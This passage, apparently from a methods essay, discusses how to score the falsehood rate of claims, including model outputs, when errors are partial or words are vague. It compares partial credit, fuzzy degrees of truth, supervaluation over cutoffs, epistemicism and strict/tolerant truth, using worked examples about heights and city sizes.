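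Reporting both the partial-credit score and the share of answers within tolerance can show whether failures were near misses. *TerraBench* (2026), which tests models on environmental data, gives full marks inside a tolerance and halves them for each further tolerance width. With a tolerance of 4%, an answer of 112 for 100 would earn a quarter of the marks. The model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B earned 7.49% of the available marks and had 5.89% of its answers within tolerance. Partial credit added so little that most of its failures must have been well outside the tolerance. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) uses the same five tolerances as Alzubi and colleagues but excludes partial credit from its reported success rates.

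One could try to build severity into the average. Evans and colleagues do this by raising the inaccuracy of each claim to a power, so that small errors count for little. Vietnam's school-leaving exam does the opposite. Its questions contain several statements to judge, and the marks rise faster than the number of correct judgements. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) applies these marking rules to language models. Suppose a question has four statements and both approaches use squares. The first mistake lowers the mark by 0.44 if the mark is the square of the share judged correctly, but by only 0.06 if the penalty is the square of the share judged wrongly. The Vietnamese approach suits an examiner who wants to certify that a candidate is reliable, and the approach of Evans and colleagues suits a regulator who wants to prevent serious harm, but neither average can be read as the share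 of claims that were false.

The median error ignores gross errors as long as they affect fewer than half of the claims, a weakness that *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) points out. The paper also describes the 90th-percentile error, which only a tenth of the claims exceed. An auditor could report both next to the falsehood rate, for instance a median error of 0.3% and a 90th-percentile error of 6%.

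## Degrees of truth for vague words

Partial credit depends on the size of a claim's error, but "Ann is tall" has no error to measure, no matter how precisely the auditor measures Ann's height. The auditor could still score the claim between 0 and 1 if truth comes in degrees. Philosophers call theories of truth with degrees "fuzzy", after the fuzzy logic that engineers and computer scientists also use.

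### Similar heights, similar truth

Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, argues that any accurate theory of vagueness must include degrees of truth. His argument starts from a definition of vagueness. As Weatherson (2004) roughly states it in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, a word F is vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the respects that matter for F, the claims that each is F are very similar in respect of truth. For "tall", the only respect that matters is height.

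"Weighs over 20 kilograms" fails this test. If one suitcase weighs a gram more than 20 kilograms and another a gram less, the claim is true of the first and false of the second, although they weigh almost the same. "Heavy" passes, because nobody would say that a couple of grams makes the difference between a heavy suitcase and one that is not heavy.

If the definition is right, two truth values are not enough. Imagine a thousand people standing in line from shortest to tallest. If "tall" is simply true or false of each person, it must switch from false to true between two neighbours of nearly the same height, and false is not very similar to true. Adding a third value, "borderline", only replaces one jump with two. With a whole range of values, the degree to which "tall" is true can rise along the line as gradually as height does.

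### A membership function for "tall"

To score claims this way, the auditor needs a membership function, a rule that turns a height into a degree of truth. Here is a simple one for adults, which rises in a straight line from 0 at 170 cm to 1 at 190 cm:

tall(*h*) = (*h* − 170) ÷ 20 for heights between 170 and 190 cm, 0 below that range and 1 above it

| Person | Height | "… is tall" | "… is not tall" |
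|---|---|---|---|
| Ed | 168 cm | 0 | 1 |
| Ann | 178 cm | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 180 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carl | 186 cm | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dora | 195 cm | 1 | 0 |

The last column uses the standard rule for "not", which subtracts the degree from 1. The usual rules for joining claims are just as simple:

- "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two.
- "A or B" is as true as the truer of the two.

So "Ann and Carl are tall" gets 0.4, and "Ann or Carl is tall" gets 0.8.

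The function also gives an answer to the sorites argument, whose doubtful premise is that if a man of some height is tall, a man one millimetre shorter is tall too. Under a common rule in fuzzy logic, the truth of "if A, then B" is 1 minus the drop in truth from A to B, or 1 if there is no drop. Being a millimetre shorter lowers the truth of "he is tall" by at most 0.005, so every instance of the premise is at least 0.995 true. But over the 200 steps from 190 cm to 170 cm, these drops add up to 1, which takes "he is tall" from fully true to fully false.

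This explains rather well why people find the premise so hard to reject. It is nearly true, and it is easy to confuse with Smith's principle, which says only that "tall" is *almost* as true of the shorter man as of his neighbour. The function still sets an exact minimum height for being completely tall, 190 cm, which one could object to, but the degree of truth falls only slightly just below it, to 0.995 at 189.9 cm.

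### A graded falsehood rate

Suppose a speaker calls all five people in the table tall. The degrees of truth add up to 2.7, so their average is 0.54. Subtracting this from 1 gives a graded falsehood rate of 46%. An auditor who instead counted everyone 180 cm or taller as tall would mark the claims about Ann and Ed false and report a falsehood rate of 40%.

The two methods differ more when a height changes slightly. If Ben turns out to be 179 cm, the auditor with the cutoff must raise her rate from 40% to 60%, while the graded rate goes from 46% to 47%. Using only five claims exaggerates the advantage, but the graded method still avoids large changes in the rate when a height changes by a centimetre.

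However, the graded rate depends on how the auditor splits sentences. "Ann and Carl are tall" gets 0.4 as a single claim, because the rule for "and" takes the lowest score among its parts. Split into two claims, it gets 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.6.

### Ann is tall and Ben is not

The best-known objection to fuzzy theories concerns this rule for "and". Suppose Ben is taller than Ann, "Ann is tall" has a degree of 0.4, and "Ben is not tall" has a degree of 0.5. The rule then gives "Ann is tall and Ben is not" a degree of 0.4, the same as "Ann is tall" alone. But no consistent use of "tall" makes the combined claim true, because any line that counts Ann as tall also counts Ben as tall.

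*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) is an early source of this kind of objection. The objection appeals to links between vague claims that hold even in the penumbra, where neither claim is clearly true. Philosophers therefore call these links penumbral connections.

One reply is to change the rule for "and". Fuzzy logic has many candidates, including one that multiplies the two degrees. Another, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds them and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. Under that rule, "Ann is tall and Ben is not" correctly gets 0, because 0.4 + 0.5 is less than 1. The rule gives 0 whenever the person called tall is no taller than the one called not tall.

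But Ben counts as tall whenever Ann does, so "Ann is tall and Ben is tall" should have the same degree of truth as "Ann is tall", which is 0.4.

| Rule for "and" | "Ann is tall and Ben is not" | "Ann is tall and Ben is tall" |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |
| What the heights require | 0 | 0.4 |

Each rule gives "Ben is tall" and "Ben is not tall" the same score. Ben's degree is 0.5, so the two claims are equally true, and any rule that uses only degrees of truth must score them equally.

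A fuzzy logician can say that the English word "and" doesn't always follow the same rule. If the grader uses Łukasiewicz's rule for the first claim and the usual rule for the second, both scores are right. But to know which rule to use, she has to notice that Ben is taller than Ann, and the degrees don't include that information.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington has a better reply. She accepts degrees of truth, which she calls verities, but combines them as one combines probabilities. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity that B has on the supposition that A is true. If we suppose that Ann is tall, "Ben is tall" has a verity of 1 and "Ben is not tall" has a verity of 0. So the two claims get 0.4 × 0 = 0 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, as the heights require. (A verity still isn't the probability that the claim is true, since the auditor knows everyone's height.)

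In *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, Williams (2011) recommends a closely related idea that goes back to David Lewis and Hans Kamp in the 1970s. A claim's degree of truth is the share of reasonable cutoffs for "tall" on which the claim is true. If the cutoffs are spread evenly from 170 to 190 cm, Ann is tall on 40% of them, and "Ann is tall and Ben is not" is true on none.

The drawback of both proposals is that the grader can no longer work out the score of a joint claim from the scores of its parts alone. She also has to know how the parts are related, which is easy with two heights but harder with a claim like "the city is large and its transport is good".

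An auditor can avoid scoring "and" by splitting every sentence into simple claims, and Williams remarks on how much one can do with degrees for simple sentences alone. But splitting can hide a mistake. If she splits "Ann is tall and Ben is not", the two claims score 0.4 and 0.5, an average of 0.45. Neither claim captures the speaker's one clear mistake, which is to imply that Ann is taller than Ben. That implied claim is exact and false, so she should add it to the list.

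### Half-true contradictions

The same rule for "and" gives "Ben is tall and not tall" a score of 0.5, because both parts score 0.5. "Ben is tall or he isn't" also scores 0.5, so a contradiction and a truism oddly count as equally true. An auditor who followed these rules would mark the truism as half false.

Smith keeps the laws of ordinary logic despite this. As Williams explains it, a sentence is "assertion-grade" if its degree of truth is at least 0.5 and "inference-grade" if its degree is above 0.5. A conclusion follows from a premise if the conclusion is assertion-grade whenever the premise is inference-grade. This gives the textbook results for both "A or not A", which never falls below 0.5 and so is always good enough to assert, and "A and not A", which never rises above 0.5 and so is never good enough to reason from.

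Williams thinks this rescues logic in name only. Smith also holds that a person's confidence in a vague claim should match its expected degree of truth. Someone who knows that Ben is half-tall should then be 50% confident that he is either tall or not tall, and 50% confident that he is both tall and not tall. Logic is supposed to justify full confidence in the first and none in the second. So people can no longer use Smith's logic to decide what to believe, which is a large part of why they care about logic. Williams grants that Smith has made a strong case for degrees of truth as a stable theory, but he finds it implausible that anyone should have middling confidence in a contradiction.

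### Do people accept "tall and not tall"?

Philosophers long treated it as obvious that such contradictions are false, and Fine dismissed them in a single sentence. Two experiments published in 2011 tested whether ordinary speakers agree.

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 undergraduates at Simon Fraser University a picture of five men in a police line-up. The men's heights ranged from 5 ft 4 in to 6 ft 6 in. For each man, the students marked four sentences as true, false or "can't tell". The man in the middle was 5 ft 11 in, or about 180 cm, which happens to be Ben's height. These were the answers about him:

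| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted the contradiction than rejected it, and acceptance was highest for this man and fell towards both ends of the line-up. A fuzzy theorist would expect that pattern, since "tall and not tall" reaches its highest degree of truth, 0.5, halfway up the scale.

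The individual answers fit much less well. Under every rule for "and" discussed above, including Edgington's, a joint claim can't be truer than either of its parts. So anyone who accepts "he is tall and not tall" ought to accept both "he is tall" and "he is not tall". Of the 34 students who called the contradiction true, only one also called both parts true, and eleven called both parts false.

Alxatib and Pelletier think "tall" has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, a man is tall only if he counts as tall wherever one reasonably draws the line. On the weak reading, he is tall if he counts as tall for at least one such line. Listeners prefer the more informative reading, so they interpret "he is tall" and "he is not tall" strongly and reject both for a man of middling height. "Tall and not tall" would be true of nobody on the strong reading, so listeners use the weak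 one and take the phrase to mean that he is a borderline case.

The second experiment used a finer scale. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, showed 149 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square. In the first pair the two shapes were as far apart as the screen allowed, and in the last they touched. Each student rated one of four sentences for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). One of the sentences was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square".

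Few students can have thought the sentence was "half true", although the average ratings seem to support fuzzy theories. The averages were just above 2 at both ends and peaked at 4.1 for the third pair, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, where a half-true sentence belongs. But each student's highest rating averaged 5.3. More than half of the students gave a 6 or a 7 to at least one pair, and 7 was by far the most common highest rating. The averages peaked lower because students disagreed about which pair was the borderline case. Fourteen students gave every pair a 1, as a philosopher who rejects all contradictions would.

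A fuzzy theorist could say that a 7 on this scale sometimes expresses only half-hearted assertion. Ripley doesn't rule this out, but points out that the theorist would then have to say what kind of scale would measure degrees of assertion. His own theory, on which borderline contradictions are fully true as well as false, has the opposite problem of explaining why the highest ratings averaged only 5.3.

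The students may have given "near" one meaning in the first half of the sentence and another in the second, in which case they weren't accepting a contradiction. Ripley tested for this with the wording "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses "near" only once, and ratings were no lower. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which "near" changes meaning between uses, as "you" does when a speaker turns to someone else. Ripley allows that a subtler version might work, in which people judge the two halves separately by slightly different standards.

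Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2015), in *Pragmatic Interpretations of Vague Expressions*, use only three values, 0, ½ and 1. They call a sentence strictly true if it has the value 1 and tolerantly true if it has at least ½. Listeners interpret a sentence strictly if it could be strictly true, and tolerantly otherwise. "Adam is tall and not tall" can never be strictly true, so it communicates that Adam is borderline. They concede that the first version of this idea gave the wrong result for longer sentences. It implied that "Adam is tall and Adam is not tall, or John is rich" means only that John is rich, because only that part can be strictly true. They fix this by considering each way a sentence could be made true.

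The experiments weaken one objection to fuzzy scoring. An auditor who gives "Ben is tall and not tall" a 0.5 is closer to what many people think than one who scores it as an obvious falsehood. But the experiments don't address the case of Ann and Ben, because neither asked about sentences comparing two people. Someone who says "he is and he isn't" about a man of 180 cm is plausibly describing a borderline case, while someone who says that Ann is tall and Ben isn't has probably got their heights the wrong way round.

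### Why 0.43 and not 0.42?

The membership function assigns a degree of truth of 0.43 to the claim that a woman of 178.6 cm is tall. It seems unlikely that the meaning of "tall" fixes this figure to two decimal places. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) traces the usual name of this objection, "artificial precision", to the philosopher Susan Haack, who used it against fuzzy logic in 1979. The objection is that people who disliked a single arbitrary boundary between tall and not tall have replaced it with infinitely many, one for each degree.

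The auditor also has a practical problem, because the choice of 170 and 190 cm was a matter of convention and other choices look equally good. Alxatib and Pelletier discuss an earlier study by Bonini and colleagues (1999), which asked 652 students at Italian universities about various vague words. In the first trial, the smallest height at which students thought it true to call a man tall averaged 178.3 cm, and the greatest height at which they thought it false averaged 167.2 cm. If the auditor ran her function between those two averages, Ann would get 0.97 instead of 0.4, and the graded falsehood rate for the five claims would fall from 46% to 19%.

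According to Williams, Smith replies by separating two questions. The first is why truth changes gradually as height does, which degrees of truth explain. The second is why nothing settles exactly what the degrees are. Smith thinks this indeterminacy arises because people's use of a language doesn't pick out a single correct interpretation of it, and that it isn't a kind of vagueness. Instead, there is a range of acceptable interpretations, each with its own membership function. Ann may be tall to degree 0.4 on one and 0.35 on another, and no fact makes either figure the right one.

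Smith uses degrees as well as the cloud because he thinks a sudden jump from false to true misrepresents how vague words work, wherever the jump falls. If he filled the cloud with ordinary sharp cutoffs, as the theory in the next section does, each one would have such a jump.

The cloud suggests that an auditor could sensibly report a range. Suppose the auditor accepts any function that rises over 20 cm and starts between 168 and 172 cm. Ann's degree is then between 0.3 and 0.5, and the graded falsehood rate for the five claims is between 40% and 52%. Reporting this range is less impressive than reporting 46%, but more honest. The ends of the range are still exact, though, and they depend on which functions the auditor accepts.

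Smith expects this question and argues that "acceptable interpretation" is not itself a vague term, though it may have more than one acceptable interpretation. He needs the term not to be vague because he states his theory in ordinary two-valued logic, and critics accuse fuzzy theorists of doublethink for using that logic to explain why it doesn't fit vague language. Smith answers that there is no doublethink if the words he uses to state the theory aren't vague.

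Williams doubts that Smith can keep vague words out of a theory of meaning. Smith's answer might work if such a theory needed only mathematical models and the one technical term "acceptable interpretation". But linguists state the meanings of words one at a time, in ordinary vocabulary that is full of vague terms, and then reason about those statements in the ordinary way, so the charge of doublethink returns. An auditor can use a membership function as a scoring convention without settling this dispute, but the dispute matters if she claims that her 0.4 is a fact about the word "tall".

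### Approximate numbers on the same scale

Some defenders of degrees of truth would also use them for approximate numbers. Suppose a hotel's website lists the beach as 500 metres away, and the real distance is 540. The claim seems mostly true, much as "tall" is mostly true of Carl. Nobody has agreed on a margin for "500 metres", either. An error of one metre is clearly acceptable and an error of ten kilometres clearly isn't, but even a complete record of the writer's thoughts might not show where the limit lies. So it seems natural to score both kinds of claim from 0 to 1.

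The objection is that the website's error is a distance, 40 metres, and to convert it into a degree of truth the auditor has to choose the error at which credit reaches zero. On a linear rule, the claim is 0.6 true if credit reaches zero at 100 metres and 0.9 true if it reaches zero at 400. A guest with a bad knee can't work out from either score how much further she has to walk. She can if the auditor reports that the stated distance is 40 metres too short, and that figure doesn't depend on any choice by the auditor.

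Critics of fuzzy truth similarly argue that when someone calls a crowd "large", the listener wants to know what the speaker would count as large, and that a truth value of 0.7 doesn't provide this information. They prefer to treat vagueness as uncertainty about which meaning applies, and they allow that some of this uncertainty may remain even when all the physical facts are known.

Defenders reply that vagueness doesn't behave like uncertainty. If I am 90% sure that a field is a rectangle, I must be at least 90% sure that its corners are right angles, since all rectangles have them. But "the field is rectangular" can be a good description, say 0.9 true, of a field with no exact right angles. I don't find this decisive, because mentioning exact angles makes people stricter about what counts as "rectangular", just as the word "exactly" makes them stricter about clock times.

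A more modest defence uses degrees of truth only to rank claims. Anyone who calls Ann tall has to call Ben tall, and anyone who calls Ben tall has to call Carl tall. The cutoff in the ranking varies with the situation, so a basketball coach may call only Dora tall while a tailor calls Carl tall as well. This avoids artificial precision, because the numbers indicate only order. But an auditor can't average a ranking, so she would have to give up the graded falsehood rate. She also couldn't rank the hotel's 40 metres against "Ann is tall", since nothing about heights or distances puts the two in a common order.

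The auditor therefore creates a single scale for both kinds of claim by choosing functions for each. She can avoid this choice for a plain figure by recording the error in the figure's own units, but not for "tall", which has no error to record. For a claim such as "it will begin around 2pm", she needs to record both the delay in minutes and a degree of truth for "around".

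## Truth on every reasonable reading

An auditor who doesn't want to give "large" a degree of truth can list the places where a reasonable speaker might draw the line and check the claim against each. If the claim is true in every case, she doesn't need to know where the line is. Philosophers call this approach supervaluationism, and Fine worked it out for vague words in 1975. A sharpening is an admissible way of making a word completely precise, and a claim that is true on every sharpening is supertrue.

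### Five cutoffs for "large"

Suppose people reasonably disagree about how many inhabitants make a city large, and the auditor accepts five cutoffs, from 100,000 to 500,000 in steps of 100,000. (A full list would include every number in between, but five are enough to show the method.) She then proceeds as follows:

1. Take one cutoff and evaluate the claim as though "large" meant exactly that. With a sharp cutoff, every claim is either true or false by ordinary logic.
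2. Do the same with the other four cutoffs.
3. Call the claim true if it was true every time, false if it was false every time, and otherwise neither.

| Claim | Cutoffs on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The city of 900,000 is large | all five | true |
| The city of 60,000 is large | none | false |
| The city of 250,000 is large | 100,000 and 200,000 | neither |
| The city of 350,000 is large | 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 | neither |
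| The city of 250,000 is large or it isn't | all five | true |
| The city of 250,000 is large and the city of 350,000 isn't | none | false |

Fine calls the rule a principle of non-pedantry, on which "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". Braun and Sider use the same test for approximate truth, while Fine uses it to define truth.

The last two rows show what the method adds. "It is large or it isn't" is true because every cutoff makes one half true, although neither half is true on every cutoff. Anyone who calls the smaller city large and the bigger one not large is wrong on every reading, like the speaker who called Ann tall and the taller Ben not tall.

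In Fine's example, a blob is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening counts the same shade as both colours. "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, because on some sharpenings the blob is pink and small, and on others it is not.

Some of these links connect different words, so the auditor can't always list sharpenings for one word at a time. If she is checking claims that use both "large" and "small", she needs pairs of cutoffs, with the one for "small" always below the one for "large". Fine thinks such links occur throughout the language. For example, if sociology counts as a science, then psychology must too.

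He also wants recorded truths to remain true when people later make their words more precise. If a statistics office next year defines a "large city" as one with at least 300,000 inhabitants, the auditor can keep her verdicts of "true" and "false", because 300,000 was already on her list. She only has to revisit the claims she marked "neither".

### From verdicts to a range of falsehood rates

Suppose an auditor checks 100 claims, of which 80 are true on every reading, 5 are false on every reading and 15 depend on the reading. As with claims that an uncertain reference value leaves undecided, she can report a range. If each of the 15 unsettled claims could go either way, the limits are

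lowest rate = claims false on every reading ÷ claims checked = 5 ÷ 100 = 5%

highest rate = claims not true on every reading ÷ claims checked = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

This range can be far too wide. Suppose the 15 unsettled claims are all about cities of 350,000 people, and the speaker called eight of them "large" and seven "not large". If "large" covers cities of that size, the seven "not large" claims are false, and adding the five other false claims brings the share of false claims to 12%. If it doesn't, the eight "large" claims are false, and the share is 13%. No reading gives 5% or 20%, because every reading makes one of the two groups true and the other false.

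So the auditor should calculate the falsehood rate for the whole set of claims on each sharpening, and report the lowest and highest of those rates. The result depends on how the unsettled claims are related:

| The 15 unsettled claims | Possible falsehood rates |
|---|---|
| 8 cities of one size called "large", 7 called "not large" | 12% or 13% |
| 15 cities of one size, all called "large" | 5% or 20% |
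| 15 unrelated vague words, one claim each | any whole percentage from 5% to 20% |

Scoring each reading separately also makes it easier to compare speakers. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, including the same 15 about "large" cities, but the second model gets two more dates wrong. Depending on how "large" is read, the first model's error rate is between 5% and 20%, and the second's is between 7% and 22%. These ranges mostly overlap, but the second model's error rate is two points higher on every reading, so the vagueness of "large" doesn't affect which model made more mistakes.

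The narrow range of 12% to 13% assumes that "large" means the same thing in all 15 claims. That is reasonable if the claims come from one gazetteer. If some come from an article about Iceland and others from an article about China, the speaker may well have used a different cutoff in each, so the auditor should let the cutoff vary between articles.

### Weighting the readings

Some readings are more natural than others, and an auditor can reflect this by giving them weights that add up to 1. Williams recommends this idea, from Lewis (1970) and Kamp (1975), for degrees of truth. According to *Kamp (1975): Two Theories about Adjectives* in Linglib, a library of formalised linguistic theories, Kamp's models contain a set of "completions", corresponding to sharpenings, and a probability measure over them. Kamp also used completions to explain comparisons. The city of 350,000 is larger than the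 city of 250,000 because every cutoff that makes the city of 250,000 large also makes the city of 350,000 large, but not the reverse.

With equal weights on the five cutoffs, a city of 350,000 is large on 60% of the readings. The weighted falsehood rate for the eight "large" and seven "not large" claims, together with the other 85, is then

0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 13% = 12.4%

The auditor gets the same figure by scoring each claim separately. Each "large" claim counts as 0.4 of a false claim and each "not large" claim as 0.6, so the total is 5 + 8 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.6 = 12.4 false claims. The weighted rate therefore doesn't depend on how the claims are related, though the range does. If the speaker called all 15 cities large, the weighted rate would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%, which isn't the rate on any reading. An auditor who publishes the weighted rate should therefore also publish the range.

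For simple claims, the weighted view uses the same arithmetic as the graded falsehood rate in fuzzy theories, but a score of 0.6 means something different. A fuzzy theorist who gives "the city of 350,000 is large" a 0.6 thinks the claim is partly true. On the weighted view, the claim is plainly true or plainly false on each reading, and 0.6 is the combined weight of the readings that make it true. The two views also give different scores when claims are joined, as they did for Ann and Ben.

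The weights are hard to justify, and even equal weights give different results depending on how the range is divided. Suppose the cutoff for a large city could be anywhere from 100,000 to 500,000 people. If every number in that range gets the same weight, a city of 250,000 is large on about 38% of the readings. But people often compare cities by ratio, so one could instead give every doubling the same weight, counting the stretch from 100,000 to 200,000 as much as the stretch from 200,000 to 400,000. The same city is then large on about 57% of the readings. An auditor could base the weights on a survey of where people draw the line, but without one she should treat the resulting percentage with suspicion.

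### A sharp boundary that nobody can know

Epistemicists, most famously the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think that a single sharpening is correct, so every claim is either true or false. Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, contrasts this view with his own theory, in which some claims are neither.

If Williamson is right, the falsehood rate in the example is exactly 12% or exactly 13%, and no one can find out which. The auditor can still score each borderline claim by the probability that it is false. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that "large" covers cities of 350,000, she gets 12.4% again. The 60% now measures her uncertainty about whether such cities are large, a question that supervaluationists think has no factual answer.

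The advantages of epistemicism are that every vague claim is true or false, ordinary logic applies without changes, and the auditor doesn't need a third verdict. But its defenders have to explain why nobody can find the boundary. In his 1994 book *Vagueness*, Williamson argues that the boundary depends on how people use the word. If they had used "large" very slightly differently, the boundary would have been in a slightly different place, and nobody would have noticed. So someone who correctly guesses that it lies at 312,406 is right only by luck and doesn't know where it is.

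If there is a boundary, this is a good explanation of why nobody knows where it is. It is much harder to believe that people's use of the word sets the boundary at 312,406 rather than 312,407. Williamson answers that use determines the boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. His answer is consistent, but it gives a doubter no reason to change her mind.

An auditor can use the probabilities without believing in the boundary. Lawry suggests that people deciding what to say find it useful to assume that the language has a correct interpretation, which he calls the epistemic stance. But the theory the auditor accepts can matter when a verdict has consequences. Suppose a regulator fines speakers for claims that are more likely false than true. With equal weights on the five cutoffs, "the city of 250,000 is large" is 60% likely to be false, so an epistemicist would impose the fine.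 A supervaluationist would not, because on that theory the claim isn't false.

### Two verdicts for each claim

Strict and tolerant truth can serve as another rival rule, which gives each claim two verdicts. Cobreros, Egré, Ripley and van Rooij also use it to explain "tall and not tall". *Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2012) introduces the idea with a man called John, who has to divide a group of people into tall and not tall as sharply as he can. Later, someone asks him about one person in the group and lets him adjust his first judgement. If that person looks about as tall as somebody John classed as tall, John may call that person tall too, even if he first classed them as not tall.

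In the same way, suppose someone draws the line for "large" at 300,000, and differences of up to 50,000 people don't matter. Suppose also that there are cities of every size. Then:

- A city is tolerantly large if at least one city of similar size is above the line.
- A city is strictly large if every city of similar size is above the line.

A city counts as similar to itself. "Not large" is tolerantly true of a city if it isn't strictly large, and strictly true if it isn't even tolerantly large.

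| Population | Above the line? | Strictly large? | Tolerantly large? | Tolerantly not large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360,000 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 320,000 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 270,000 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 240,000 | no | no | no | yes |

The two cities in the middle are borderline cases, because they are tolerantly large and also tolerantly not large.

This theory preserves the intuition behind the sorites paradox better than its rivals do. "If one city is large, so is any city of similar size" is tolerantly true without exception. The paradox doesn't follow, because tolerant truths can't be chained together. Each step from a city of 360,000 to one of 320,000, then 270,000, then 240,000 is tolerantly true, but "the city of 240,000 is large" is not. The drawback is that a grader who has passed one claim as tolerantly true can't use it as a premise for passing the next.

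In an audit, the two verdicts give two rates, the share of claims that aren't even tolerantly true and the share that aren't strictly true. If 80 of 100 claims are strictly true, 5 aren't even tolerantly true, and 15 concern borderline cities, the rates are 5% and 20%, however many of the 15 cities the speaker called large. This seems fair if 15 different people made those claims, since each drew the line in an acceptable place. But if one gazetteer lists eight of the cities as large and seven others of the same size as not large, it is inconsistent, and a grader who relies on tolerant verdicts will miss that.

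The theory also differs from supervaluationism on "he is tall or he isn't". If Adam is borderline, the sentence is supertrue but not strictly true. In their later paper, Cobreros and colleagues cite an experiment in which most ordinary speakers did not accept such a sentence about a borderline man. This result counts against supervaluationism as an account of what people say. The sentence relies on the law that every claim or its negation holds, which Fine had already conceded is counterintuitive for vague words. He kept the law because he saw no other adequate way to account for the links between claims.

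Cobreros and colleagues try to explain some of those links by the rules of conversation. Suppose Al and Bob are equally tall and both are borderline cases of "tall". "If Al is tall, so is Bob" sounds right and "if Al is tall, Bob isn't" sounds wrong, but both are tolerantly and not strictly true. The second sentence could be strictly true only if both men were clearly not tall, and a speaker who believed that should just have said that Bob isn't tall. The first sentence could also be strictly true if both were clearly tall, so there can be a reason to say it. This explains why people avoid the second sentence, but a grader who goes by strict and tolerant truth still has to score both sentences the same.

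### Truth gaps with probabilities

Lawry thinks probabilities alone are not enough, because they treat every borderline case as uncertainty about where a sharp line falls. He imagines a witness who testifies that a robbery suspect is short. If the suspect is clearly short, nobody can object, and if he is clearly not short, the witness risks a charge of perjury. At heights in between, people might disagree with her description but wouldn't accuse her of lying. Lawry therefore uses two thresholds, with borderline cases between them.

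The thresholds themselves may be uncertain, and so may the suspect's height. Lawry covers both with probabilities and calculates two numbers for each claim:

lower belief = probability that the claim is clearly true

upper belief = probability that the claim is not clearly false

The gap between them is the probability that the claim is borderline. He also defines a midpoint, which counts a borderline claim as half true. The two numbers separate the man behind the closed door from the man in plain view, who get the same single score:

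| "He is tall", said of | Lower belief | Upper belief | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hidden man who is 2 m or 1.5 m tall, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a visible man of 1.8 m who is certainly a borderline case | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

This deals with the problem of a single accuracy scale for thin evidence and vague wording. An auditor can subtract each number from 1 and average the results over all the claims. In the example with 100 claims, this gives 5% to 20% when all the facts are certain. If ten of the 80 true claims rest on a source that she trusts only 90%, she expects one more of them to be false, and the range moves to 6% to 21%. Poor evidence moves the whole range, while vague wording widens it. (Because she averages claim by claim, this range also ignores any links between the 15 unsettled claims.)

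Lawry explains the midpoint in terms of bets. Suppose two people bet on whether the next person through the door will be tall, and agree to toss a fair coin if that person is a borderline case. The midpoint is then the fair price of a bet that pays £1 if "tall" wins. Lawry calls it a truth degree only reluctantly, because it measures what someone believes rather than how true the claim is.

Lawry also shows when the fuzzy rule for "and", which takes the smaller of two scores, follows from these probabilities. One version of his theory uses truth tables in which "borderline and borderline" is always borderline. In that version, the rule holds if the only uncertainty is about how vague the words are, so that the possible interpretations can be ordered from vaguest to sharpest. A score of 0.6 for "the suspect is short" then means a 20% chance that he is clearly short and an 80% chance that he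 is borderline. In the supervaluationist version, the rule holds only in special cases, and never for "short and not short", which is always false. Fuzzy scores can therefore be useful, but an auditor would have to check that Lawry's conditions hold before combining them with this rule.

### Who decides which readings are reasonable?

All these methods except epistemicism depend on a choice about how far usage may reasonably vary. Supervaluationists make this choice when they decide which sharpenings are admissible. Fine's formal theory takes "admissible" as a basic notion and doesn't define it. An admissible sharpening has to keep the clear cases as they are and respect the links between claims. These requirements rule out a cutoff of ten inhabitants for a large city, but they don't settle whether 100,000 is acceptable.

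Adding a sharpening to the auditor's list can turn a verdict of "true" or "false" into "neither", but never the reverse. If she adds a cutoff of 1,000,000, the verdict on "the city of 900,000 is large" changes from "true" to "neither". If she accepts every cutoff that anybody has ever defended, she may end up scoring every vague claim as "neither".

Before she sees the claims, she can make the choice less arbitrary by collecting published definitions or by asking a sample of speakers where they would draw the line. She should also publish the falsehood rate for each cutoff. A reader who thinks 100,000 is absurdly low for a large city can then ignore that reading and see how the results change.

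"Admissible" also seems to be vague. Fine discusses Herbert, a borderline case of a bald man, and his friend James, who has a few fewer hairs. James may be a borderline case of a borderline case, since it may be unclear whether he is clearly bald. Similarly, suppose the auditor is sure that the cutoffs from 200,000 to 400,000 are reasonable but unsure about 100,000. Then "the city of 150,000 is large" is false on all the cutoffs she is sure about, but neither true nor false if she includes 100,000.

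The choice of cutoffs can change the range a good deal. Suppose the grader uses only the three middle cutoffs and gets 12% to 13%, and four of the five claims she marked false call a city of 150,000 large. If she adds the cutoff of 100,000, those four claims are true on that reading, and its falsehood rate is 8%, so the range becomes 8% to 13%.

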